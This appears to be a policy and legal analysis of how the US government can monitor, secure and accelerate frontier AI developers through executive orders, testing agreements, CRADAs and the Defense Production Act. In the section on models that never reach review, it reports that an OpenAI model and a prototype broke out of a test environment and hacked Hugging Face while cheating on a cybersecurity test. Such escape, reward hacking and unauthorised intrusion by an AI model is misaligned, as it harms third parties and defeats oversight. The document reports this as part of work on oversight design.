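# Legal instruments for a graduated relationship between the US government and frontier AI developers

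## Three modes of relationship and the legal tools behind them

Frontier AI developers train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. In the United States they are private-sector companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and Congress has passed no general law on how the federal government should deal with them. Officials instead rely on statutes written for other purposes, such as the Korean War-era Defense Production Act and the export rules for goods with military uses, and on several kinds of research agreement, contract and security clearance. An agency chooses among these mostly according to what it wants from the developer.

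Under monitoring, the government learns what a developer's models can do and how the company handles them, without directing the work. Under security hardening, the developer raises its protection against theft, sabotage and insiders, either with government help or because the government requires it. Much of the concern is about model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, since anyone who copies them has the model. Under acceleration, the government uses money, priority, sites or purchases to speed up development or deployment.

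A government can combine the three modes and move between them in either direction. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), combines elements of all three. It told agencies to design a voluntary framework for examining unreleased models, to strengthen the cyber defense of government systems, and to look for grant money for AI that finds software vulnerabilities. The government has also moved from requirements to voluntary participation. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* covers in detail, had the Commerce Department require developers to report on their training runs, safety tests and protection of weights. Trump rescinded that order, and developers can choose not to join the 2026 framework.

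The government can also harden a developer's security without accelerating its work. For example, it could help a hypothetical company, Developer X, guard the weights of an unreleased model in testing without buying from the company, lending to it or giving it priority for chips. If the threat passed, the government could end its help and the company could continue testing.

### What gives an instrument its force

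A company complies with a legal instrument for one of four reasons: it agreed to, it wants the money, it wants a status only the government can grant, or the law punishes refusal.

The newest arrangements rest on consent. Six companies signed a White House accord in September 2026, and in December they set deadlines for carrying it out, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Each company is to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by December 31, and to have minimum standards for its technical controls by January 31, 2027. The pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) is a more formal voluntary arrangement, in which a federal laboratory and an outside partner agree to work together and the partner gets no federal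 money.

Where consent is not enough, the government can pay. One way is an other transaction (OT), a federal agreement that is not a procurement contract, grant or CRADA and is therefore exempt from most procurement rules. Loans, loan guarantees and purchase commitments are available under Title III of the Defense Production Act (DPA), the 1950 statute that lets the President prioritize, allocate, finance and survey industrial production for national defense. LawAI points out that officials could attach tracking or licensing conditions to Title III deals, though the amount in the fund that pays for the deals would limit officials' influence. The government can also withhold business by designating a supplier a supply-chain risk, a finding that lets an agency exclude the supplier from certain procurements.

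Status works more slowly. A facility clearance is a government finding that a company may have access to classified information, and a company under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) must mitigate the FOCI first. A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) is a privately run organization with a long-term special relationship to one agency. In both cases the organization accepts rules in return for the benefits of the status, and the rules lose their influence once it no longer wants to keep that status.

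Command does not require the company's consent. Under Title I of the DPA, the government can place a rated order, which a company must accept and perform ahead of unrated ones, or use allocation, the power to control the distribution of materials, services and facilities. The Commerce Department can require a license before an item leaves the country, and can send one company an "is informed" letter, a notice that a named item or transaction now needs a license. Export controls can also apply inside the United States, where, as LawAI explains, showing a controlled item to a foreign national can count as an export. A license requirement on the unreleased model of Developer X, an invented company, could shut out as many as 1,000 of its staff, depending on which nationalities the requirement covered.

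In practice, the line between consent and command is blurry. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the DPA against Anthropic unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. Anthropic was refusing to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) thought the legal arguments were close on the most likely demand, but added that Hegseth did not need to win in court, because a credible threat was enough if it changed the company's behavior. An agreement that a developer signs under such a threat is formally voluntary, but anyone judging how well it will last should know about the threat.

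Few instruments belong to one mode only. Most can serve two or three, depending on the terms that officials write into them.

| Instrument | Source of force | Monitoring | Security hardening | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments | Consent | Early model access, outside audits | Internal controls | Early access for trusted partners |
| CRADA | Consent | Joint testing with a federal laboratory | Joint security research | Shared expertise, no federal money |
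| Other transaction | Money | Test access as a term | Prototype defenses | Quick prototype funding |
| Loans and purchases | Money | Reporting as a condition | Security as a condition | Capital and assured demand |
| Supply-chain risk designation | Money withheld | Little | Keeps a supplier out of agency systems | None for the excluded company |
| Facility clearance | Status | Company can receive classified findings | Vetted staff and sites | Opens classified contracts |
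| FFRDC sponsorship | Status | Standing outside evaluators | Secure place to test | Long-term research capacity |
| DPA orders | Command | Compulsory surveys | Priority for security equipment | Priority for chips and construction |
| Export license requirement | Command | Applications reveal recipients | Blocks transfer of weights | None; slows the company |

Nearly every legal tool can be used for monitoring, so monitoring is the easiest mode to start and to return to. Restriction is not a separate mode. When officials block a transfer or bar a supplier, they cite security, and slowing the developer may be a side effect or the goal.

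### What every instrument needs

Each of these requires a statute, an agency with the power to act under it, money to carry it out, and a way to end it.

An executive order cannot substitute for the statute. LawAI concludes in its memorandum that existing law could not support a full system for tracking and licensing frontier models, although parts of one could rest on the DPA, the export rules, conditions on federal funding and consumer protection law. Trump wrote in the June order that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting.

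An agency that relies on a statute can still claim more power than courts will allow. Under the major questions doctrine, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026), courts require "clear congressional authorization" when an agency claims a power of extraordinary breadth or of great economic and political significance. They are even more skeptical when the agency finds that power in an old statute that nobody had read that way before. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine against student loan cancellation, which the government had based on a power to "waive or modify" loan requirements. Using the DPA to license AI models would look much like that case. Rozenshtein argues, however, that some compulsion is safe because Congress plainly meant the DPA to direct industry, though the legal case weakens as a demand moves away from priority access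 to products that a company already sells.

It is uncertain how much weight the major questions doctrine still carries. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (February 2026), the Court held 6–3 that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not let the President impose tariffs. Only three of the six relied on the doctrine, so that part of the opinion does not bind other courts. Ronald Levin, a law professor, concluded in The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) that the doctrine may matter less in future than it had seemed to. Even if it does, a stretched reading of the DPA could still fail in court, since Justice Kagan and two colleagues reached the same result in the tariff case through ordinary statutory interpretation.

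A court ruling against an order also doesn't undo it quickly. Lower courts ruled against the tariffs, then paused their own rulings during the appeal. The government collected more than $200 billion before the Supreme Court decided, about a year after Trump announced the first tariffs. He has since reimposed some of them under other statutes. A developer facing an order of doubtful legality has to plan for a long wait and for the possibility that the government may reissue the order under another law.

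The next requirement is delegation, since Congress gives most of these powers to the President, who delegates them to agencies. According to LawAI, six agencies share the DPA's Title I powers under a standing executive order, and the Commerce Department holds the Title VII power to demand information. But only the President can make the findings that a Title III award requires, so Pentagon officials cannot start one on their own.

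Funding also limits the June order. Agencies are to carry it out "subject to the availability of appropriations". This is a stock phrase, but it has a real effect, because an agency with no budget for testers cannot do the testing.

Some instruments expire automatically. Under the June order, access to a model lasts up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to other trusted partners. Biden's reporting rule had no such limit. It required information on an "ongoing basis", which LawAI calls unusual, since earlier surveys under the same power covered an industry at a single point in time. The DPA itself expires unless Congress renews it. The extension that Rozenshtein described in February 2026 ran through September of that year, so anyone planning an order under the act first has to check whether a later extension is in force.

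### Who holds the powers

The first agency developers meet is usually CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models. Its new official name is the title of NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which presents the agency as industry's main contact in government for testing. CAISI is small and its position is unsettled. In October the administration was planning to move three of its senior officials to the White House, according to an account by The Information that Reuters relayed in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). In November the Associated Press reported, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), that CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The AP story, which also ran as PBS News' *Staff at U.S.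 center for AI safety* (2026), added that the White House had asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices. This matters for an instrument that depends on consent, because a company that hands over an unreleased model wants to know who will see the results.

The National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's signals intelligence and code-breaking arm, has the most specific role in the June order. Its director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified process that measures how good a model is at cyber operations. The rest of the scheme was also not public in September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had finalized the voluntary framework in August but had not released it.

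The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, matters mainly as a buyer and as the overseer of Title III awards. The Energy Department holds the DPA's priority powers over energy supplies and owns the national laboratories, nearly all of which contractors run as FFRDCs. Trump's June order gives the department no named role. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in the Commerce Department, issues export licenses and "is informed" letters. It also administers the rules for rated orders and conducts the DPA's industry surveys, so it has a role in all three modes.

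### Control without ownership

A government could gradually gain control over much of what a developer does, without owning any of it, by adding one legal instrument to another. In 2024, AI governance researchers Cheng and Katzke called this soft nationalization, in which the state uses a wide set of policy levers to influence an industry's direction and uses while private owners stay in place. They contrasted it with total nationalization, the traditional form, in which the state takes full ownership and control. Cheng and Katzke expected Washington to use more of these levers as its security concerns grew, and to attempt a takeover only as a last resort, because it would damage competition and face enormous legal and financial obstacles.

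Those obstacles matter a great deal to officials who see AI as an ordinary industry, but probably much less to officials who believe a model endangers the country. The better reason to expect the soft kind is that ownership would add little. Officials who mainly want to know what a model can do, protect its weights from theft and be able to rely on supply in a crisis can pursue each of those aims without owning shares in the developer.

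Owning shares in a company need not give the government control of it. Trump said in June 2026 that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes*). A month later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was reportedly suggesting that leading AI companies give US sovereign funds five percent of their equity (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). A stake of that size would by itself give officials little say over a model's release, whereas a license requirement can delay one. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) argues for full public ownership and compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction. Adam Thierer opposes government control in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026),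 describing calls for nationalization as something every major technological revolution provokes.

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* forecasts that government control will escalate in stages, from visibility into what developers are doing, to conditions on training and release, to operational integration with defense and intelligence work. Outright nationalization would follow only if those measures fail or a crisis comes. The record so far is less orderly, since compulsory reporting was introduced under Biden and dropped under Trump, a step back in the essay's sequence. The essay may still be right about the long run, and it has evidence that developers' cooperation is becoming less voluntary. AI executives reportedly now believe that the government expects early access to their new models, whether or not any rule requires it.

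Its best case is a dispute in June 2026 over Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's powerful Mythos 5 model. The government directed a temporary restriction on access because it believed it had learned of a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions. Public reporting suggested that Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had raised the alarm. No settled procedure established who could delay a model its developer had judged ready, and the company, its cloud provider, intelligence agencies and White House officials appear to have improvised one.

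## Monitoring by agreement: testing arrangements and cooperative research agreements

Officials and a willing developer can agree before any crisis on who will examine a new model, when, and who will see the findings. By December 2026 the government had tried this in three ways: testing agreements between CAISI and individual companies, the voluntary framework under Trump's June order, and an accord that six companies signed with the President. None lets officials stop a release, and some let them see much less than others do. A CRADA could put the same work on firmer terms, because Congress wrote many of its rules into statute.

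### CAISI's testing agreements

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic became the first developers to agree to give CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, access to major new models before and after release. CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI entered testing agreements on May 5, 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

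For these tests, developers frequently supply a version of the model with its safeguards (the training and filters that make it refuse dangerous requests) reduced or removed. Testers can then learn what the model could do for someone who had found a way around the refusals. This matters more for national security than how well the model refuses, which is mostly what testers learn when they ask the public version for help with a cyberattack.

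Specialists from across the government can take part in the testing and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, which CAISI needs when a good test question would reveal a weapons secret or when a model's answer would be dangerous to circulate. The developer decides what to change, and NIST describes the result as "voluntary product improvements".

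CAISI also works with companies that build tests. In October, Scale, which supplies AI data and evaluations, published a chemistry benchmark called DualChem through a partnership with the agency (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). The benchmark is meant to help agencies judge the risk of models in chemistry, which the June order leaves out.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the original two agreements gave the public no view of the testing and did not include every frontier company. The May agreements covered more companies but still not all of them, since NIST's announcement did not name Meta, and they did little to make the testing more visible to the public.

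### The June order and its August deadline

Executive Order 14409 gives CAISI almost no role. Trump assigned the design of the voluntary framework to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and told them to consult NIST, CAISI's parent. Under the text in the Federal Register, a developer can ask whether a model still under development counts as a covered frontier model. If it does, the developer can give the government access and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who will get early access. The government accepts requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and the use of the developer's intellectual property.

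Under the order, the government's 30-day review comes before release to trusted partners, which can happen much earlier than the public release that news reports usually cite. If a developer releases in stages, the review would therefore end before the first outside users got access.

The order also creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. If a model leaked from a government computer during the review, the developer would need a contract or a statute to sue under.

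The agencies had 60 days, until August 1, and accounts conflict on whether they met the deadline. Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026) counted it as missed because no framework had been publicly confirmed. But on August 3 a White House official said the framework "was complete by the deadline", while declining to say what was in it (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The agencies most likely finished a text on time and showed it only to selected companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft. On August 4 a larger group that included Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft went to Washington to review the framework, and Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) found it unclear even then whether the text was final.

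People briefed at the White House described some of the framework's contents to Axios (*Scoop*, 2026). The framework covers only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, that have state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with limits on employee access and detailed logs of who used it. Officials from several agencies would take part, with no single office in charge.

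The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders could not find out, including whether a developer that joined could still share its model with foreign governments.

In September, 28 organizations, from the free-market Americans for Prosperity to the left-leaning Center for American Progress, objected to the secrecy and asked Trump to release the text (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). They accepted that some portions might have to stay confidential, but objected that officials were also withholding the standards, structure and procedures. They argued that this favors the largest companies over smaller and open-source developers and leaves Congress to write law without knowing current practice. Industry sources in Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close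 hold fuels industry concerns* also worried that companies that were not briefed may not opt in because they know too little about the process.

According to Axios, the White House responded that unclassified material need not be broadcast to everyone. That is true, and there is good reason to hide the threshold at which a model's cyber skills count as dangerous, since a developer could otherwise tune a model to score just below it. But the rules on who may handle a model and how a company applies could be public without helping anyone cheat.

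### How voluntary the review is

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a critic of government control, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" in remarks quoted by both Semafor and Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). In the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 高 (2026), *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, quoted Georgetown University analyst Jessica Ji, who similarly called it a "soft compliance system" in which a company has no room to refuse once the White House decides that its model is a security risk.

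The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) attributed the pressure on developers to export controls. The Commerce Department imposed them on two Anthropic models in June, ten days after the order, and the firm concluded that staying out of the voluntary review now carries significant risk. But the episode also weakens the case for joining, because Anthropic had given the government a preview of the model beforehand and the controls came anyway. Developers get no safe harbor in return for access. Officials could easily fix that by promising a fixed notice period, say ten days, before restricting any model a company had submitted for review. They would need an exception for emergencies, and companies would worry about how often officials used it.

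Anthropic got out of the controls by entering a further monitoring agreement. According to lawyers at Spencer Fane, its commitments include giving the government pre-release access, quickly reporting new ways around its safeguards, and setting aside computing power for joint research. Commerce reserved the right to restore the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments, but set no criteria for deciding whether it had. The arrangement is formally an agreement, and probably a fairly durable one while the threat of renewed controls remains credible. Other developers have no reason to make similar agreements unless officials threaten them too.

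### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On September 29, 2026, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord with Trump, whose administration now calls AI "super intelligence". (Later White House statements list SpaceX, which owns xAI.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, set out its four layers of control:

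1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from breaking into outside systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

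The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Each company is to announce its internal team, its auditor and a roadmap for its technical controls by December 31, Stan reported. The minimum standards due on January 31, 2027, are a firm commitment. The wording for the last layer is looser, and each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet by the same date to review compliance, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

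Signatories to the accord face no penalty beyond embarrassment for openly missing a deadline. Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. The Federal Trade Commission might, however, bring a deception case against a signatory that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor.

For monitoring, the accord's bigger weakness is that auditors and internal teams in the four layers report to the company's own board, and nobody has to report to the government. The accord is better understood as a promise of self-monitoring, which officials could turn into government monitoring by asking for the auditors' reports. It also does not cover the same set of companies as CAISI's agreements. Microsoft has a CAISI agreement but is not among the accord's six signatories, while Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but are not in NIST's announcement.

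One advantage of the accord over the June order is that its controls apply during training. The signatories also wrote that the measures might eventually make sense as law or regulation, so the accord could serve as a trial run for a statute.

### What a CRADA contains

Congress created the CRADA in 1986 by amending the Stevenson-Wydler Technology Innovation Act, and its rules are now in section 3710a of title 15 of the US Code. Congress wanted to move inventions from federal laboratories to companies that could sell them. The statute suits model testing surprisingly well because it already settles several issues that a company wary of testing would raise.

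**Who may sign.** The government's signatory is a federal laboratory, which the statute defines broadly enough to include most places where federal employees do substantial research or engineering. NIST qualifies and signs CRADAs routinely. A White House policy office would not qualify, so if senior CAISI officials move to one, as the administration has planned, the agreement and its protections would stay with NIST. Almost anyone can be the other party, including companies, universities, foundations and state governments. Congress told laboratory directors to prefer businesses in the United States that agree to manufacture the resulting products substantially in this country. For companies under foreign control, directors can consider whether the foreign government gives American organizations similar access.

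**Approval.** The agency that owns a government-run laboratory can reserve 30 days to reject or change an agreement. At contractor-run laboratories, which include most Energy Department sites, the agency normally approves a joint work statement first.

**What each side may contribute.** The laboratory can provide staff, services, facilities, equipment and intellectual property. The partner can provide all of these, plus money. The laboratory may keep and spend the partner's money, although federal agencies generally have to hand outside money to the Treasury. It may also use the money to hire people who do not count against the agency's staffing limits.

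Under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a federal laboratory can lend a developer its testers and its supercomputer, but it cannot pay the developer, even for its engineers' time. A CRADA also cannot replace a procurement contract, so an agency that only wants to use a model must buy access through ordinary procurement.

**Intellectual property.** The partner may keep title to inventions that its own employees make alone, and normally gives the government a license to use them for government purposes. For inventions by laboratory employees, the laboratory must offer the partner the option of an exclusive license in a field agreed beforehand. The government keeps the right to use those inventions. In exceptional cases, such as an unmet health or safety need, the government can require the partner to license them to others.

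These rules concern inventions, but testing mostly produces scores, prompts, transcripts and methods for defeating safeguards. The parties have to write their own terms for those.

**Protection from disclosure.** Anyone can request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act. The act exempts confidential commercial information that a company gives the government, but this exemption fits poorly when the government produced the information itself, as when CAISI's own testers discover a working attack on a model's safeguards. Under a CRADA, the laboratory must not disclose the partner's confidential commercial information. It may also withhold the results of the joint work for up to five years if they would have counted as confidential had they come from the partner. Because withholding results is optional, the parties can agree to publish some and withhold others.

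Congress left termination terms to the parties. Template agreements commonly let either side leave on about 30 days' written notice but keep the confidentiality duties in force afterwards.

### Whether CAISI's agreements are CRADAs

NIST described the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic as memoranda of understanding. In May 2026 it called the new and renegotiated texts only "agreements" and "collaborations", which leaves their legal form open. NIST probably chose memoranda for the most sensitive relationships deliberately, since it had told members of its 2023 AI safety consortium that they would have to sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA). NIST says it drafted the current agreements to be flexible enough to respond quickly to advances in AI, and a memorandum is easier to negotiate and revise than a CRADA.

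A memorandum of understanding usually records what two sides intend, and neither can sue the other for changing its mind. This may not matter much to a company that trusts CAISI, since a federal employee who leaks trade secrets commits a crime whatever form the agreement takes. The form matters more for test results, because under a memorandum a developer would have to rely on the general exemptions to the disclosure law, which protect only some results. Classification would protect more, but it would also keep the findings from most of the people who could fix the model.

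A CRADA would also give CAISI clear authority to accept the computing power Anthropic has promised, if that computing power is for the agency's own researchers. Without a CRADA, CAISI would need another legal basis, such as a power to accept gifts, and a gift from a company whose product it is testing would look bad.

A CRADA could be too slow for an emergency. Lawyers on both sides would need weeks to agree on fields of use and data markings, while a memorandum might take days. The parties can start with a memorandum and replace it with a CRADA once testing is routine.

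### How a CRADA can accelerate: extreme-ultraviolet lithography

The most famous CRADA was for chipmaking research, not monitoring. In the 1990s chipmakers needed a way to print finer circuits than existing light sources allowed. Three Energy Department laboratories, Lawrence Livermore, Sandia and Lawrence Berkeley, had been working on extreme-ultraviolet light, drawing on government-funded optics and laser research. When federal support for the project fell away in the mid-1990s, industry took over the funding.

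In 1997 Intel, AMD and Motorola formed EUV LLC and agreed to put in $250 million over three years. The money went from the companies to the project, as the CRADA rules require. The laboratories supplied scientists, equipment and years of earlier work, and EUV LLC could license the results to toolmakers. Other chipmakers joined later. By 2001 the partners had a working prototype machine.

The prototype was a success, but the benefits did not stay in the United States, where Congress had wanted them. The Dutch toolmaker ASML joined the effort in 1999, after committing to do some research and purchasing in the United States, and in 2001 it bought Silicon Valley Group, an American toolmaker that was also taking part. Chipmakers began commercial production with the technology only around 2019, and ASML is the only company that makes the machines.

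The precedent shows that a CRADA can speed up an industry without federal money going to companies, provided the laboratories have something the companies lack. In lithography, the laboratories had a team and knowledge of the physics. Frontier AI developers know more about training models than any federal laboratory does, so a general AI research CRADA would probably add little. The laboratories do have an advantage in nuclear weapons knowledge, classified threat information and secure computing sites, but these are useful mainly for testing and security. They speed up development only indirectly, for instance by giving a developer good evidence that a model is safe, which can help it release the model sooner.

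The sums also show a risk that was minor in lithography. A chipmaker that pays for optics research can at worst waste its money, but a developer that pays for the testers of its own model gains influence over the people who judge it.

### Models that never reach the review window

Axios reported that officials at the August 4 meeting encouraged companies to share models as close to public release as possible instead of early-stage ones. A practical case for this is that half-trained models change from week to week, testers are scarce, and the version the public will use is the one most people want checked.

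A model can do harm before anyone decides to release it. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research prototype had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Lawyers at Spencer Fane say that no one had told the models to do this and that they were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. The government had worked closely with OpenAI before GPT-5.6 came out that month, according to Forlini. But the June framework would not have brought the prototype to officials' attention until OpenAI planned to release it, and a company may never release a model that it uses only for its own research.

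This gap will grow as developers rely more on their own models to build the next ones. Americans for Responsible Innovation, the policy group that organized the September letter, has proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described this as a way to give Washington a closer look at that work. Such a requirement needs its own legal basis, which the next section discusses. But a willing developer can close most of the gap by contract. CAISI already evaluates unreleased models, so the obstacle is the event that triggers a test, which the parties can agree to change.

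Developers will object that testing every internal version would slow research and expose their most valuable secrets. The Congressional Research Service also warns that gathering sensitive model details in federal systems would make those systems a target. These are good arguments against handing over every version, but they are much weaker against a rule that applies only when a company starts using a model widely in its own work and that lets officials test it on the company's machines.

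Getting the parties to publish more is harder, because often neither wants to. CAISI has stopped publishing its research, and developers rarely want a bad score in the news. It would also be reckless to publish a method for defeating a model's safeguards before the developer has fixed them. But the parties could safely publish that a test took place, what subjects it covered, and whether the developer changed anything as a result. Outsiders could then at least tell whether testing was happening.

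### An outline CRADA for Developer X

Suppose Developer X, which has 4,000 staff, finishes training its unreleased model in January, gives it to most of its engineers in February, and plans to offer it to trusted partners in September. Under the June framework, the government's window would open in August at the earliest. Officials would miss six months in which the model was writing the company's code.

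The draft below moves the first test to February. All its terms are invented.

| Clause | Draft term |
|---|---|
| Parties | NIST, acting through CAISI, and Developer X |
| Purpose | Joint research on measuring the model's cyber, chemical and biological capabilities |
| Start of testing | X notifies CAISI before more than 100 employees use a model, or before the model runs unsupervised with internet access; testing begins within ten days |
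| X contributes | A version with reduced safeguards, computing power and two engineers, but no cash |
| CAISI contributes | Six testers, test questions and access to a classified site, but no funds |
| Custody | Weights stay on X's machines unless both sides agree in writing; X logs every session |
| Staff access | X names 20 people to receive detailed findings and checks export rules before including a foreign national |
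| Data | CAISI protects X's confidential information, and protects joint results for up to five years |
| Publication | CAISI publishes the date, subject areas and outcome of each test within 60 days of release, or after one year if X never releases the model |
| Inventions | X keeps its own; the government keeps its test questions and a license to use joint tools |
| Changes | Either side may propose an annex, for example on protecting weights; each annex ends after 12 months unless both renew it |
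| Termination | Thirty days' notice; CAISI returns or destroys X's material and announces that the agreement has ended |

The threshold of 100 users is a compromise. A lower number would cover more models but disrupt more experiments, while a higher one would let a small research team run a dangerous prototype undetected. The separate trigger for unsupervised internet access is meant to cover that case.

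X contributes no cash so that it never pays the people who grade its model. Providing computing power raises a milder version of the same problem, because X could bias a result by withdrawing it, though not easily by providing more. The parties should therefore fix the amount at the start.

The limit on who receives findings protects both X and the government. Detailed results might include technical information that export rules cover. If X's best safety engineer is one of its 1,000 foreign nationals, X may need a license before that engineer can read the report.

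The annexes make the agreement easy to scale up. In a period of higher concern, the parties could add one on insider threats or on testing at a classified site. When it lapses, they return to ordinary testing without renegotiating the rest. CAISI would still have to find the staff. If no tester is free, a developer that promised a test within ten days of a notice should be allowed to go ahead, since otherwise a staff shortage at CAISI would turn a voluntary test into a licensing requirement.

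None of these terms can stop X from leaving on 30 days' notice if a rival releases a stronger model and X's executives decide that testing takes too much time. The draft's only sanction is the public announcement in the termination clause, which would probably deter a company that sells to banks and hospitals more than one whose customers do not care about the withdrawal. Developers do have reasons to stay, since they get free expertise and early warning of threats, and the government might otherwise turn to export controls. They disagree about whether voluntary arrangements are enough. Yicai reported that Anthropic favors mandatory testing and a government power to block dangerous models, while Google prefers an independent, federally supervised body to verify voluntary audits.

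## Requiring information by law

Voluntary agreements do little when a developer refuses to share what it knows about a model, or when officials want the same facts from every company so that they can compare the answers. The government's main alternative is Title VII of the Defense Production Act, which lets it demand information without a company's consent. It has used this power on AI developers once, under Biden. The power will lapse on December 11, 2026, unless Congress extends it.

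### How the Act is built and when it lapses

Congress passed the DPA in 1950 with seven titles, and three survive. Title I lets the government put its orders ahead of a company's other work, and Title III pays for new productive capacity. Title VII contains the Act's definitions, the power to require information, a provision allowing competitors to cooperate if the President approves, the government's review of foreign investments, and the Act's termination clause.

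All three titles of the Act depend on the term "national defense". In 1950 it meant military and atomic energy programs. Congress later added energy production, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure, as Mehra (2025) recounts in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the free-market Mercatus Center. Critical infrastructure includes computer systems, so questions about a model's hacking ability fit the Act fairly easily, unlike questions about bias in hiring software.

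Most of the Defense Production Act is temporary. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) counts at least 53 reauthorizations since 1950. Some lasted five or six years, but the recent ones have been short. The Act lapsed in October and November 2025. Congress revived it until January 30, 2026, then used the annual defense bill to extend it to September 30. Trump signed the latest extension, part of a stopgap spending law, on September 2, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026). The law's text, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), changes the date in the Act's termination clause from September 30 to December 11 and does not change its powers. A separate law that protects companies when they share data on cyber threats also expires on December 11.

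As of early December, Congress had not passed a longer extension of the DPA. Lawmakers expected another stopgap lasting until February or March, according to *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell 2026). That stopgap would probably extend the DPA, as the September law did. The annual defense bill could also extend it. In June the House Rules Committee (2026) received an amendment to that bill containing text from a House proposal to rewrite the DPA. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke 2026), but it was not yet law. Until one of these measures passes, officials planning a survey have to treat December 11 as the DPA's end date.

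Four provisions continue even if the rest of the Act lapses:

- **50 U.S.C. 4514** bars wage and price controls unless Congress authorizes them, and limits the use of Title I for chemical and biological weapons.
- **50 U.S.C. 4557** protects companies from liability for obeying orders under the Act.
- **50 U.S.C. 4558** lets competitors make voluntary agreements that the President approves, with a defense against antitrust suits.
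- **50 U.S.C. 4565** is the basis for reviewing foreign investments.

The third of these could matter for monitoring. LawAI suggests that developers could use it to exchange information about dangerous capabilities, adopt common safety standards, or even agree on a pace for larger training runs, all of which they might otherwise avoid for fear of antitrust law.

The Act's termination clause covers nearly all of Title VII, and the information power is not among the exceptions. The power's own text allows its use for two years after the Act ends, so government lawyers could argue that it outlasts the other powers. This conflict would give a company that wanted to delay handing over information a good excuse to go to court.

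### Who may ask, and what a company must answer

Section 705 of the Act (50 U.S.C. 4555) gives the President the power to require information. A standing executive order delegates that power to the Commerce Department, where BIS normally uses it. CAISI is in the same department but has no such power of its own, so its testers would have to work through BIS or get a new delegation from the Commerce Secretary.

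Officials can use the power to collect whatever information is "necessary or appropriate" to enforce or administer the Act, or to study whether American industry can support the national defense. BIS usually relies on the second purpose. In November 2026, for example, BIS and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 manufacturing entities to find out what is holding back 3D printing in defense production, according to a notice on Newsroom America. BIS last surveyed the AI industry in 1994, according to LawAI.

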